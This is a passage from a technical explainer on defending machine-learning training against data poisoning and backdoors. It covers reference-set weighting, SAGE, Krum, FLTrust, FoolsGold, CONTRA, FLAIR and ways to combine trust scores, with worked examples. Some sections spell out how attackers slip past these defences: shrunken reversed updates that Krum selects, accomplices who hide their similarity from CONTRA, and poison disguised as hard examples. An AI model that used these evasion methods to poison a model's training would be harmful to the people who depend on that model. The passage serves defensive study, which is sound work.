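| Sends only correctly labelled poison | 86 | 0.85 |

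The score identifies the contributor who flips labels, but it barely separates the third contributor from the honest one. The third contributor would earn a good reputation by sending only poisoned data.

Tracing a model's mistake back to particular training data may later provide better evidence. If the trainer has kept the individual marks, he can correct the wrong ones and recompute r. Some federated learning systems use no reviewers and compute reputation from the model updates that participants send.

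### Comparing a source with trusted examples

A trainer with a small trusted reference set can score a source that has no history at all. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert measure how differently a model can perform on the source and on the reference set:

dᵢ = the largest value, over all models h, of |errorᵢ(h) − error_T(h)|

Here errorᵢ(h) is the error of model h on source i, error_T(h) is its error on the reference set, and dᵢ is called the discrepancy. If the source has correct labels and covers similar cases, each model has about the same error on both, and dᵢ is close to 0. If the source has flipped every label, a model that is perfect on the reference set gets everything wrong on the source, and dᵢ is 1. If the source has flipped a random fifth of its labels, dᵢ is 0.2.

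When there are two classes, the trainer can estimate dᵢ without trying every model. He flips all the labels in one of the two datasets, merges the datasets and trains a classifier on the result. A model that fits the flipped labels is wrong about the original ones, so training favours a model that does well on one dataset and badly on the other.

The trainer then chooses the source weights αᵢ that make this sum as small as possible:

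∑ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(∑ αᵢ² / mᵢ)

Each source i has a weight αᵢ. These weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each example from source i gets a weight of αᵢ/mᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of examples from that source.

The first term is the average discrepancy of the data in use, and minimising it alone would put all the weight on the closest source. The second term reflects the risk of relying on too few examples, and is smallest when every example counts equally. λ controls the balance between the two terms.

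For example, suppose two sources have 100 examples each, with discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.25. If λ is 1, the first source gets all the weight. If λ is 5, the first gets about 65% and the second about 35%, and larger values of λ bring the weights closer to equal.

Konstantinov and Lampert took the sum from a limit they proved on the trained model's error, and this limit grows with both terms. They left out a term for the model's complexity because it would be about the same for every source.

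If privacy rules stop the sources from sharing their data, the trainer can share the reference set and each source can compute its own discrepancy. A malicious source could report a false value, so the paper suggests running the calculation on secure hardware. Sharing the reference set also shows an attacker what data to imitate.

#### Product reviews

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products. Each product was the target in turn, and the model classified its reviews as positive or negative. The trainer had 100 trusted reviews of the target product and 100 reviews of each of the other products.

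The average error was 0.289 with the source weights, 0.301 with only the 100 trusted reviews, and 0.312 with all the data weighted equally. The gain over the trusted reviews alone was only 1.2 percentage points. Nobody had poisoned the reviews, so the test shows that the method can find relevant sources but gives little evidence of how well it resists attacks.

#### Images from corrupted sources

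The second test used 37,322 photographs of animals. The task was to predict whether the animal had a given attribute, such as being black, from a list of 85. One group of 500 images served as the reference set, and 59 other groups of 500 served as sources. The researchers corrupted between 0 and 59 of the sources in six ways, including shuffling the labels, blurring the images and turning 30 percent of the pixels black or white.

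The 85 attributes and six kinds of corruption gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. The table shows how often the weighted method did clearly better than the two simple alternatives.

| Corrupted sources, out of 59 | Better than reference data only | Better than all data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 of 85 | 0 of 85 |
| 10 | 505 of 510 | 115 of 510 |
| 30 | 487 of 510 | 370 of 510 |
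| 50 | 442 of 510 | 468 of 510 |
| 55 | 325 of 510 | 479 of 510 |
| 59 | 0 of 510 | 484 of 510 |

The remaining comparisons showed no clear difference, and the method was never clearly worse than either alternative. When all 59 sources were corrupt, it did as well as training on the reference set alone, which was the only clean data left. Methods that took a median across the sources' models broke down once more than half of the sources were corrupt, but a method that uses a reference set does not need most sources to be honest.

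These corruptions were crude, though, and a careful attack would be much harder to detect. If 5 of a source's 500 images are poisoned, they can change any model's error on that source, and so the discrepancy, by at most 0.01. For a model with 20 percent error, the random choice of 500 reference images already causes variation of about 0.018. A backdoor that needs only a few examples could therefore go unnoticed.

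Results can also differ between datasets. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested DUTI, another defence that uses a small set of trusted examples, on models that predict numbers. DUTI performed well overall but poorly on a dataset of Boston house prices.

### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

SAGE, the method by Han and colleagues, scores individual images and can detect subtler poison. In the main tests, its reference set had just 22 verified images, of which 20 were clean (two from each of ten classes) and two were poisoned.

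A neural network trained on a separate image collection converts each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. SAGE then estimates the probability that a training image x is poisoned:

p(x) = ∑ gⱼ exp(τ·s(x, j)) / ∑ exp(τ·s(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified images. The similarity s(x, j) is at most 1, and gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. τ controls how much the closest matches outweigh the others. SAGE removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5.

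Suppose τ is 13 and image x has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.9, p(x) is 0.83 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.7, p(x) is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

SAGE reduced the success rate of the targeted attacks on the ten-class benchmark from 15 to 100 percent of trials without a defence to at most 5 percent. Between 35 and 51 percent of the images it removed were clean, but these made up at most about 1 percent of all the clean images. A trainer could therefore also use SAGE to score contributors, since someone with 10 percent of their images flagged would stand out.

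SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91 to 13 percent, but that of Wicked-Blended only from 94 to 46 percent. On a benchmark with 200 classes, it found just half of the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30 to 10 percent.

The clean examples have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked the examples at random, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when they balanced them across classes.

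For SAGE to work, the two poisoned examples have to resemble the rest of the poison. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, and Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against that.

### When the trusted examples contain poison

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on a trusted set by adding some poisoned examples to that set.

| Defence and measure | Poison in trusted set | Clean trusted set | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
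|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD: score for recognising backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy of the trained model | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

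A single poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing. I-BAU was almost as fragile. It retrains the model on trusted images to make it unlearn the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, but poisoned images in the trusted set make the model learn that link again.

MW-Net, which uses the trusted set to learn a weight for each training example, held up best. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it was still 12 points more accurate than training with no defence. Those errors were random, however, and an attacker could choose more harmful ones.

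Expert review may not keep a trusted set clean enough. Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed about 11 percent of the poisoned images when the attack changed both the image and its label, as BadNets does. If a tenth of the original data is poisoned, about 1.3 percent of the images that pass review would still be poisoned. A trusted set of 100 images drawn from those would have a 73 percent chance of containing at least one poisoned image. For 20 images, the number of clean examples in SAGE's reference set, the chance would be 23 percent.

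Han and colleagues did not measure how SAGE performs when some of its "clean" examples are poisoned, but the formula gives some idea. In the example above, where p(x) was 0.83, if one of the 20 clean images is really poison that closely resembles x, p(x) drops to 0.59 and SAGE still removes x. With two such images, p(x) drops to 0.46 and x stays in the training data.

Other methods degrade more slowly when the trusted set is contaminated. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that finds inputs containing a backdoor trigger by comparing them with a trusted set. With a clean set, its main version scored 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.931 when 5 percent of the trusted set contained the same trigger. Adding 1 percent of examples with a different trigger made no difference, so the trusted set mainly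 has to be free of the attack the trainer is trying to detect.

A trainer with no trusted source can try to extract a clean set from the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues' method, META-SIFT, searches for a two-part split where a model trained on the first part does badly on the second. If most of the data is clean and the poison follows a different pattern, the poison should end up in the second part. In their tests, the sets it selected contained no poison under a wide range of attacks. It is much less useful for finding the poison. When Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 images it ranked as least clean, it removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average.

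## Scoring gradient agreement and building reputation from it

Audits, track records and trusted examples all take effort to collect. A trainer who has none of them can still compute how each contribution would change the model and compare those changes. In federated learning, the server often has no other evidence, because contributors send it only updates. An update is the change a contributor's own data makes to the model, usually over one or more gradient steps.

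### Krum: agreement with the nearest neighbours

Federated systems normally average contributors' updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious contributor who knows the other updates can set the average to any value by sending an update that cancels the others and adds the change he wants. Two attackers can also defeat a rule that chooses the one update closest to all the others. One sends an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group, and the other sends an update that lies at the new centre.

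Their solution, Krum, ignores distant updates. If there are n contributors and at most f are malicious, the score of contributor i is

sᵢ = ∑ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to gᵢ. A low score means close agreement, and Krum applies only the update with the lowest score.

Zahn and colleagues use the same kind of score on single examples, as if each came from a separate contributor. They convert it to q, which then feeds into ANML's combined weight:

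qᵢ = 1 − (sᵢ − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

For example, a trainer might receive five gradients for a model with two parameters. A to D are honest and P is poisoned. With f = 1, the trainer compares each gradient with its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours.

| Gradient | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 2) | 1 + 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| B = (4, 3) | 1 + 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
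| C = (5, 3) | 1 + 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| D = (6, 1) | 5 + 5 | 10 | 0.94 |
| P = (−3, −2) | 65 + 74 | 139 | 0.00 |

Krum would choose B, and P gets a q of 0. If the attacker sends (2, 2) instead, P's score falls to 4 + 5 = 9, while D's is still 10. The honest gradient D then gets a q of 0, and the poisoned gradient P gets 0.13. Unless all the scores are equal, the formula gives at least one gradient a q of 0 even when nobody is malicious, so q only ranks the gradients within a batch.

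#### How much honest updates may vary

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates all come from the same distribution and vary little. The limit on variation is strict. With 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than 3 percent of the true gradient's length. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues improved the known bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates, is robust.

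Updates computed from small batches of data often vary by far more than 3 percent, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each honest update lies 2 units away from it in a random direction. In a model with many parameters, random directions are almost at right angles, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2² + 2² = 8. An attacker sends an update of length 0.2 that points directly opposite the true gradient. It lies 1.2 units from the true gradient, so its squared distance from each honest update is about 1.2² + 2² = 5.4. Krum would choose the attacker's update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

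Sharma, Chen and colleagues tested a similar attack in *FLAIR*. The malicious contributors estimate the direction of the honest updates, reverse it, and shrink their own updates until Krum would select one. With 20 of 100 contributors malicious, a handwritten-digit classifier trained with Krum reached 8.9 percent accuracy, no better than guessing.

### FLTrust: agreement with trusted data

A server that has some trusted examples can compare each update with its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, do this in each round of training:

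1. The server trains on its trusted examples and obtains an update g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each contributor's update. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It replaces negative values with 0. The result is the contributor's trust score for that round.
4. It rescales every update to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
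5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

If g₀ is (4, 3), the poisoned gradient (−3, −2) has a similarity of almost −1 and gets no weight. The subtler poison (2, 2) scores 0.99, which is higher than honest D's 0.89. But rescaling turns (2, 2) into about (3.5, 3.5), which is close to the honest gradients and does little harm in that round.

Like other methods that use trusted examples, FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. In one test on handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues gave it fewer than 100 trusted examples and measured 4 percent error, even when 60 percent of contributors were malicious and had designed their attack to defeat FLTrust. Ordinary averaging had the same error when there was no attack.

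Sharma and colleagues got a much worse result for FLTrust on digits. When 20 percent of contributors were malicious, one attack reduced its accuracy to 34 percent. During that attack, 52 percent of the malicious contributors but only 45 percent of the honest ones had more than negligible weight. Sharma and colleagues used a re-implementation of FLTrust and a different set-up, so it is hard to tell what caused the gap. Cao and colleagues do say the trusted examples must not differ too much from the overall training data.

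### FoolsGold: similarity as a warning

Agreement with other contributors is only reassuring if most of them are honest. In the earlier spam example, ten spam messages and six genuine promotions contain the word "Harlow". On that word, each spam message has a gradient of −0.5 and each promotion has a gradient of 0.5, so the squared distance between a spam message and a promotion is 1. If the trainer assumes that at most six messages are malicious, Krum scores each message by adding up its squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours. A spam message scores 0 because nine others have the same gradient. A promotion has only five identical neighbours, so the other three are spam and it scores 3. On this word, every spam message has a q of 1 and every promotion has a q of 0.

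FoolsGold treats such close agreement as a sign of sybils, accounts run by the same party. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed it after an experiment with ten honest contributors, each holding images of a single digit (*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, 2018). They added malicious accounts that held 1s labelled as 7s. One malicious account made the model read 36 percent of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96 percent because they outnumbered the only honest contributor with images of 1s.

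FoolsGold adds up each contributor's updates over the rounds so far and measures the cosine similarity between these totals. It reduces the influence of contributors whose totals point in nearly the same direction. The totals are more informative than single updates, which vary with the random choice of training examples. Fung and colleagues use direction because an attacker can easily change an update's length, but changing its direction weakens the attack. They don't need to assume a limit on the number of sybils, though at least one honest contributor must have data for every class.

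Whether agreement should count for or against a contributor therefore depends on how similar the honest contributors' data is. When it is much the same, their updates agree and an outlier is suspicious, but when it differs widely, a group of near-identical updates is suspicious. Awan, Luo and Li found in *CONTRA* that FoolsGold, which assumes that honest contributors' data differs, often penalised them when that assumption was wrong. With 10 honest and 5 malicious contributors, its accuracy at recognising digits was 82 to 89 percent when the data was divided as in the original FoolsGold tests, but 74 to 80 percent when they varied the mix of digits more realistically.

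### CONTRA: reputation from repeated similarity

A single round gives weak evidence, so some federated systems keep a reputation score that changes after every round. This score is computed from the same updates as q, so it isn't independent evidence that the data is sound.

CONTRA, the method by Awan and colleagues, extends FoolsGold in this way. Every contributor starts with a reputation of 1. In each round:

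1. The server adds each new update to that contributor's running total and measures the cosine similarity between totals.
2. It averages each contributor's k highest similarities. The result is the contributor's alignment.
3. If the alignment exceeds a threshold, the contributor's reputation falls by a fixed step, which was 0.1 for images. Otherwise it rises by the same step.
4. The server reduces the influence of contributors with high alignment in the current round. For the next round, it selects the contributors with the highest reputations.

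Awan and colleagues tested it against label flipping from one class to another. The table shows results on handwritten digits, small photographs and loan records. The image tests had 100 contributors, with a moderately uneven mix of classes, and the loan test had 50, one per US state. Attack success is the share of test examples from the attacked class that the model put in the attacker's chosen class. All figures are percentages.

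| Data (accuracy with no attack) | Malicious | Accuracy, CONTRA | Accuracy, FoolsGold | Attack success, CONTRA | Attack success, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (90) | 5 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Digits | 33 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Digits | 50 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Photographs (84) | 5 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Photographs | 33 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Photographs | 50 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
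| Loans (85) | 5 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Loans | 33 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Loans | 50 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 |

CONTRA blocked nearly all of the intended mistakes, but overall accuracy still fell, by almost 9 points on digits when half the contributors were malicious. The intended mistakes that got through explain very little of that drop, because they affected 1.4 percent of the images of one digit out of ten, or about 0.14 percent of all test images. The rest probably comes from having less clean data and from penalising honest contributors.

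It also worked against backdoors. With a third of contributors malicious, the trigger succeeded 2.9 percent of the time on digits, compared with 18 percent under FoolsGold. On photographs, it succeeded 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent under FoolsGold.

CONTRA has more trouble catching a lone attacker than a group, because it relies on similarities between attackers' gradients. On digits, the attack success rate was 1.9 percent with 20 malicious contributors but 8.4 percent with one. Awan and colleagues reduced the lone attacker's rate to 2.7 percent by adding MultiKrum, which detects outliers.

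Accomplices can also hide their similarity. Suppose two of them each want to send (−3, −2). One adds (2, −3) and the other subtracts it, so they send (−1, −5) and (−5, 1). These are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but they add up to (−6, −4), the same total as two copies of (−3, −2). Awan and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this kind could defeat CONTRA and leave the problem to future work.

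### FLAIR: reputation from changes of direction

FLAIR, by Sharma and colleagues, compares each update with the model's previous change. They expect most parameters to keep moving in the same direction as honest training converges, while an attacker who wants to ruin the model has to reverse many of them. To calculate a contributor's flip-score, FLAIR takes the values in the contributor's update whose signs differ from those in the last overall change, squares them and adds them up. If the last change was (4, 2), an update of (5, −1) has a flip-score of 1, and the poisoned update (−3, −2) has a flip-score of 9 + 4 = 13.

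A low flip-score can also be suspicious. If an attack succeeded in the last round, honest contributors will try to reverse the damage while the attackers continue in the same direction. The server therefore penalises both extremes. With m contributors and an assumed maximum of c malicious ones, it penalises the c highest and c lowest flip-scores and rewards everyone else:

new reputation = 0.99 × old reputation + W

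Here W is 2c/m for a reward and −(1 − 2c/m) for a penalty. With 100 contributors and c = 20, a reward is +0.4 and a penalty is −0.6. Reputation starts at 0, and a contributor who lands among the extremes 40 percent of the time, as chance would predict, stays near 0 on average.

The server turns reputation R into a weight proportional to e^R, which magnifies small differences. After ten rounds, a contributor with ten rewards has a reputation of 3.8 and one with ten penalties has −5.7, so the first has about 14,000 times the weight of the second.

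Sharma and colleagues tested FLAIR against two attacks that reverse the direction of honest updates. In Full-Krum, the malicious updates lie close together to evade Krum. In Full-Trim, they are more varied, so that none of their values stands out. A fifth of the contributors were malicious. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Attack | Plain averaging | FLAIR | FoolsGold | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
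| Digits | None | 92.5 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Digits | Full-Krum | 83.0 | 87.7 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Digits | Full-Trim | 65.3 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 34.2 |
| Photographs | None | 71.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Photographs | Full-Krum | 39.7 | 61.3 | 42.3 | 65.3 |
| Photographs | Full-Trim | 47.3 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| Letters and digits | None | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.7 |
| Letters and digits | Full-Krum | 29.9 | 80.2 | 0.1 | 79.5 |
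| Letters and digits | Full-Trim | 32.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 79.3 |

FLAIR was rarely far behind the best method, while FoolsGold and FLTrust each failed badly in at least one test. FoolsGold's poor result against Full-Krum is surprising because it is designed to detect near-identical updates. But the attackers add a little noise to their updates, which can change the direction of a very short update a lot.

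Some of FLAIR's advantage may come from the server being given the exact number of malicious contributors. With that number, FLAIR remained stable on digits until 45 percent of contributors were malicious. It also reached 90 percent accuracy on digits against attackers who knew its thresholds and their own reputation weights. FABA is a simpler rule that doesn't use reputation and repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. It did about as well as FLAIR on digits when 20 percent of contributors were malicious, but began to fail at 30 percent.

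With no attack, FLAIR lowered accuracy on photographs from 71.2 to 66.9 percent. Random differences in reputation may be part of the reason. If honest contributors land among the extremes at random, the reward formula eventually gives their reputations a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a contributor one standard deviation above average would have roughly 30 times the weight of an average one, even though both are honest.

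### Two designs from 2026

TW-Fed, a system for detecting network attacks on hospital devices, addresses a privacy problem. The methods above all require the server to see individual updates, and it may be possible to reconstruct private training data from them. AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, have each contributor mask its update so that the server learns only the sum. The contributor also sends a compressed sketch of the update, which shrinks 119,812 numbers to 1,024. The server compares each sketch with the median sketch and updates the contributor's trust:

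new trust = 0.9 × old trust + 0.1 × agreement

Agreement is a number between 0 and 1 based on the cosine similarity. A contributor that keeps disagreeing loses about a tenth of its trust per round. In the experiments, malicious contributors' trust typically fell below 0.15 after 12 to 18 rounds, so their poisoned data had some effect until then.

The tests simulated 20 contributors, 16 of whom took part in each round. When 30 percent of the contributors were malicious and relabelled network attacks as harmless traffic, TW-Fed's accuracy was 97.1 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for Krum and 82.1 percent for plain averaging. TW-Fed reduced a backdoor's success rate from 91.5 to 6.8 percent, while Krum reduced it to 21.3 percent.

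With half the contributors malicious, plain averaging scored 61.8 percent, which looks odd. The attack only pushed the model towards calling traffic harmless, and a model that called everything harmless would have scored 80 percent, because 80 percent of the test traffic was harmless. The comparison with plain averaging therefore needs some caution.

TW-Fed uses no signal independent of the updates, and it relies on contributors to follow the protocol. Each contributor multiplies its own update by its trust score before masking it, and AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that the server can't verify this. A malicious contributor could skip that step, or send a benign sketch alongside a poisoned update.

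DTAFA, also intended for hospitals, does include a signal from outside the updates. Badidi and Elharrouss describe it in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*. Its trust score gives 65 percent of the weight to agreement with the median update, 20 percent to stability in the length of a site's updates, and 15 percent to how closely the site's reported mix of labels matches a global reference.

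But each site reports its own patient mix, so an attacker can copy the reference mix. An honest hospital with unusual patients would lose trust for reporting its mix accurately. For example, if the reference is half healthy and half ill, a specialist clinic that reports 10 percent healthy and 90 percent ill scores 0.54 on this signal. An audited record of the clinic's patients would be better evidence.

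Badidi and Elharrouss tested DTAFA on public photographs and text, with malicious sites that reversed their updates and made them five times as large. On photographs with 30 percent of sites malicious, DTAFA's accuracy was 33.4 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for taking the median update and 5.4 percent for plain averaging. On text, the median was slightly more accurate than DTAFA, at 21.6 percent against 20.7 percent. The model was very simple and reached only 38.9 percent on photographs with no attack, so these results are weak evidence about the large networks used on medical scans. Trust scores on photographs differed little between the two groups, averaging 0.64 for honest sites and 0.54 for malicious ones.

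### When honest data looks malicious

Most of these methods disadvantage contributors with unusual data. Awan and colleagues tested MultiKrum on digits with 10 percent of contributors malicious. When all contributors had a similar mix of digits, accuracy was 81 percent and the attack succeeded 14 percent of the time. When most contributors had only one or a few digits, accuracy fell to 68 percent and the attack succeeded 38 percent of the time.

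Sharma and colleagues found that, without any attack, 29 percent of honest contributors received more than a negligible weight under FoolsGold, 48 percent under FLTrust and 75 percent under FLAIR. A hospital with negligible weight would do the training but have almost no effect on the model.

#### Krum on Covertype

The same problem affects single examples. Zahn and colleagues tested Krum on Covertype, a dataset of 20,000 examples in seven classes, after giving 30 percent of the examples wrong labels. They trained on the 70 percent with the highest q. The error was 34.1 percent, compared with 29.3 percent when they used all the data with no defence.

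Discarding 30 percent at random would have left the share of poison unchanged and only reduced the amount of training data. Zahn and colleagues suggest that Krum did worse because the classes overlap. Legitimate examples near the boundary between two classes had unusual gradients and got low scores, while some of the poison looked normal. Krum also slightly increased the error on small images of digits, from 27.3 to 28.3 percent. But it reduced the error from 18.9 to 17.7 percent on census records and from 26.0 to 12.4 percent on the small wine dataset.

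Hard examples are difficult to separate from poison. Suppose a genuine message from a bank reads so much like spam that the spam filter gives it a 0.9 probability of being spam. Its label is 0, so its gradient is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 on each word it contains once. A spam message with the same words and a false label of 0 has the same gradient. No score based only on gradients can distinguish the two messages, but a record of who sent each one might.

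An attacker can make poison look like these hard cases. Zahn and colleagues did this on the wine data by swapping labels between easily confused classes and shifting the measurements towards those of the false class. Krum's error was 9.0 percent, about the same as the 9.3 percent with ordinary label flipping. Without a defence, the error was 26.1 percent with the disguised poison and 29.1 percent with the ordinary kind, so the disguise seems to have made the poison slightly weaker. Zahn and colleagues also combined the disguise with faked credentials, which attacks v and r as well as q.

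### The cost of comparing all pairs

Krum compares every gradient with every other, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of gradients. According to Blanchard and colleagues, it is of order n²(d + log n) for n gradients with d parameters each. Comparing 100 contributors involves 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but comparing 32,000 separate examples involves about 512 million, and the trainer would have to repeat the comparison as the model changes.

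Storage is also a problem, because the gradients of a million examples in a model with a billion parameters would take up 4 petabytes at four bytes per number. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) makes the same two criticisms of FoolsGold, which compares all pairs and has to store the contributors' models.

Zahn and colleagues suggest some cheaper approximations, although they did not compare them:

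- Compute q within small batches of examples.
- Search for approximate nearest neighbours among compressed gradients.
- Update q only at intervals during training.
- Score whole contributors when the data is federated.

In the ANML paper's experiments with up to 32,000 examples, the method took 30 to 50 percent longer than ordinary training, mostly because it had to estimate q. The model was a small network, so the overhead could be quite different for a large one.

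CONTRA took 29.4 seconds to run 100 rounds with 100 contributors, compared with 18.4 seconds for plain federated training. Methods that compare each update with a single reference avoid the growth in pairwise comparisons. FLTrust needs one comparison per contributor, plus the server's own training. TW-Fed compares sketches with their median. Its server took 96 milliseconds per round to combine the updates, compared with 146 for Krum and 62 for plain averaging.

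## Combining the scores and applying them in training

By this stage a trainer may have three scores for each example: q for gradient agreement, v for verification and r for reputation. The trainer must still combine them into one weight and decide how that weight changes the training. In ANML, Zahn and colleagues offer three rules for combining the scores and also account for the data's age.

### ANML's three rules

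#### The product

The simplest rule multiplies everything together:

w = q × v × r × T, where T = exp(−δ × age in years)

T discounts old data at a rate set by δ. Zahn and colleagues suggest a δ of 0.001 for mathematics, which halves the weight after about 700 years, and 0.1 for fast-moving research, which halves it after about 7 years.

Because the scores are multiplied, one low score reduces the weight whatever the others are. A contributor with a v of 0.1 and an r of 0.15 has a v × r of 0.015. A contributor with 0.8 for both scores has a v × r of 0.64, about 43 times as much.

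Multiplying the scores also multiplies their errors. An honest example can have a q of 0, and the product then gives it no weight, even if an independent laboratory has reproduced it. Zahn and colleagues found that the product could do much worse than Krum when v and r were unreliable, so they recommend the next rule instead.

#### The softmax blend

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

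softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / ∑ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores, and a high one makes the weights almost equal. ANML applies softmax to q and to v × r separately, then adds the results:

w = T × [α softmax(q) + (1 − α) softmax(v × r)]

Zahn and colleagues set α to 0.5 and τ to 1. Because the blend is a sum, a high q can make up for low trust. Suppose one example has a q of 0.9 and a v × r of 0.1, and another has a q of 0.4 and a v × r of 0.5. Multiplying the scores ranks the second example higher, by 0.20 to 0.09. The blend gives the first more weight, as long as the two softmax totals are similar.

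#### The two-stage gate

The third rule chooses a method after looking at the scores:

1. If v × r is above 0.35 for every example, use all the data with equal weights.
2. Otherwise, calculate the correlation between q and v × r. If it is above 0.3, use the blend.
3. If it is 0.3 or lower, use q alone, which is Krum.

The first step avoids throwing away good data when no contributor looks suspicious. The second is needed because trust scores that conflict with the gradients may be wrong or fake.

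### The same scores can leave 24 percent poison or none

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 300 of them poisoned. Every poisoned example has a v × r of 0.015 and every clean one has 0.64, so the trust scores separate the two groups perfectly. All the examples have the same q and age.

The trainer could draw examples at random in proportion to their weights, or keep the 70 percent with the highest weights, as Zahn and colleagues did in their experiments. The table shows how much of the resulting training data is poison.

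| Rule | Sampling in proportion | Keeping the top 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30% | 30% (chosen at random) |
| Product | 1% | 0% |
| Blend, temperature 1 | 24% | 0% |
| Blend, temperature 0.1 | 15% | 0% |

Multiplying the scores gives the poisoned data a total weight of 300 × 0.015 = 4.5 and the clean data a total weight of 700 × 0.64 = 448, so about one draw in 100 is poisoned.

In the blend at temperature 1, the softmax of v × r weights poisoned examples in proportion to exp(0.015), or 1.02, and clean ones to exp(0.64), or 1.90, so a clean example gets less than twice the weight of a poisoned one. That half of the blend alone would leave 19 percent poison. The other half depends on q, which is the same for every example, so it would leave 30 percent. The blend averages the two, leaving about 24 percent.

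Lowering the temperature to 0.1 removes nearly all the poison from the trust half, but the q half still lets in 15 percent.

Keeping the top 70 percent of examples removes all the poison under either rule, because a cut depends only on the order of the weights. How the trainer applies the weights can matter more than the scores. Even if q and v × r were both 0 for every poisoned example and 1 for every clean one, sampling by the blend at temperature 1 would still produce a sample that is 14 percent poison.

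Zahn and colleagues suggest that trainers who expect few attacks may prefer sampling to a cutoff. With their default blend of scores, sampling would provide almost no defence.

The blend is also sensitive to age because its weights differ so little. In this example, it gives clean data only 1.33 times the weight of poison. With a δ of 0.1, a clean example loses 26 percent of its weight in three years and then ranks below new poison. Under the product, the same example would take more than 37 years to fall below new poison.

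#### Choosing a temperature

The right temperature depends on the range of the scores. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used softmax to select training text for language models by quality instead of trust. Models trained on only the highest-rated documents excelled at some tasks but did poorly on others. Sampling at a temperature of 2 gave more consistent results.

Their ratings were not limited to the range 0 to 1, so a temperature of 2 could still separate good documents from bad ones. In the example above, softmax on v × r would need a temperature of about 0.17 to match the product's ratio of 43 to 1.

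### How much to keep

A cut can remove all the poison only if the trainer keeps no more than the clean share of the data. If a share p is poisoned and p is above 0.3, keeping 70 percent leaves at least this much poison in the training set:

(p − 0.3) / 0.7

If p is below 0.3, the trainer has to discard clean data as well. The table assumes that every clean example ranks above every poisoned one, so real results would usually be worse.

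| Poison in the original data | Poison in the kept data | Clean data discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 20% | 0% | 13% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 14% | 0% |
| 50% | 29% | 0% |

Zahn and colleagues by default poisoned 30 percent of the data in their experiments, exactly the share that their cut discards. A trainer facing a real attack wouldn't know what share was poisoned.

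When the cut discards clean data, it discards data from the least trusted contributors first. Suppose 20 percent of the data is poison, 10 percent comes from honest newcomers with a v × r of 0.10, and the rest comes from established contributors with a v × r of 0.64. Keeping the top 70 percent removes all of the newcomers' data. Sampling in proportion to v × r would instead give newcomers about 2 percent of the draws, well below their 10 percent share of the data.

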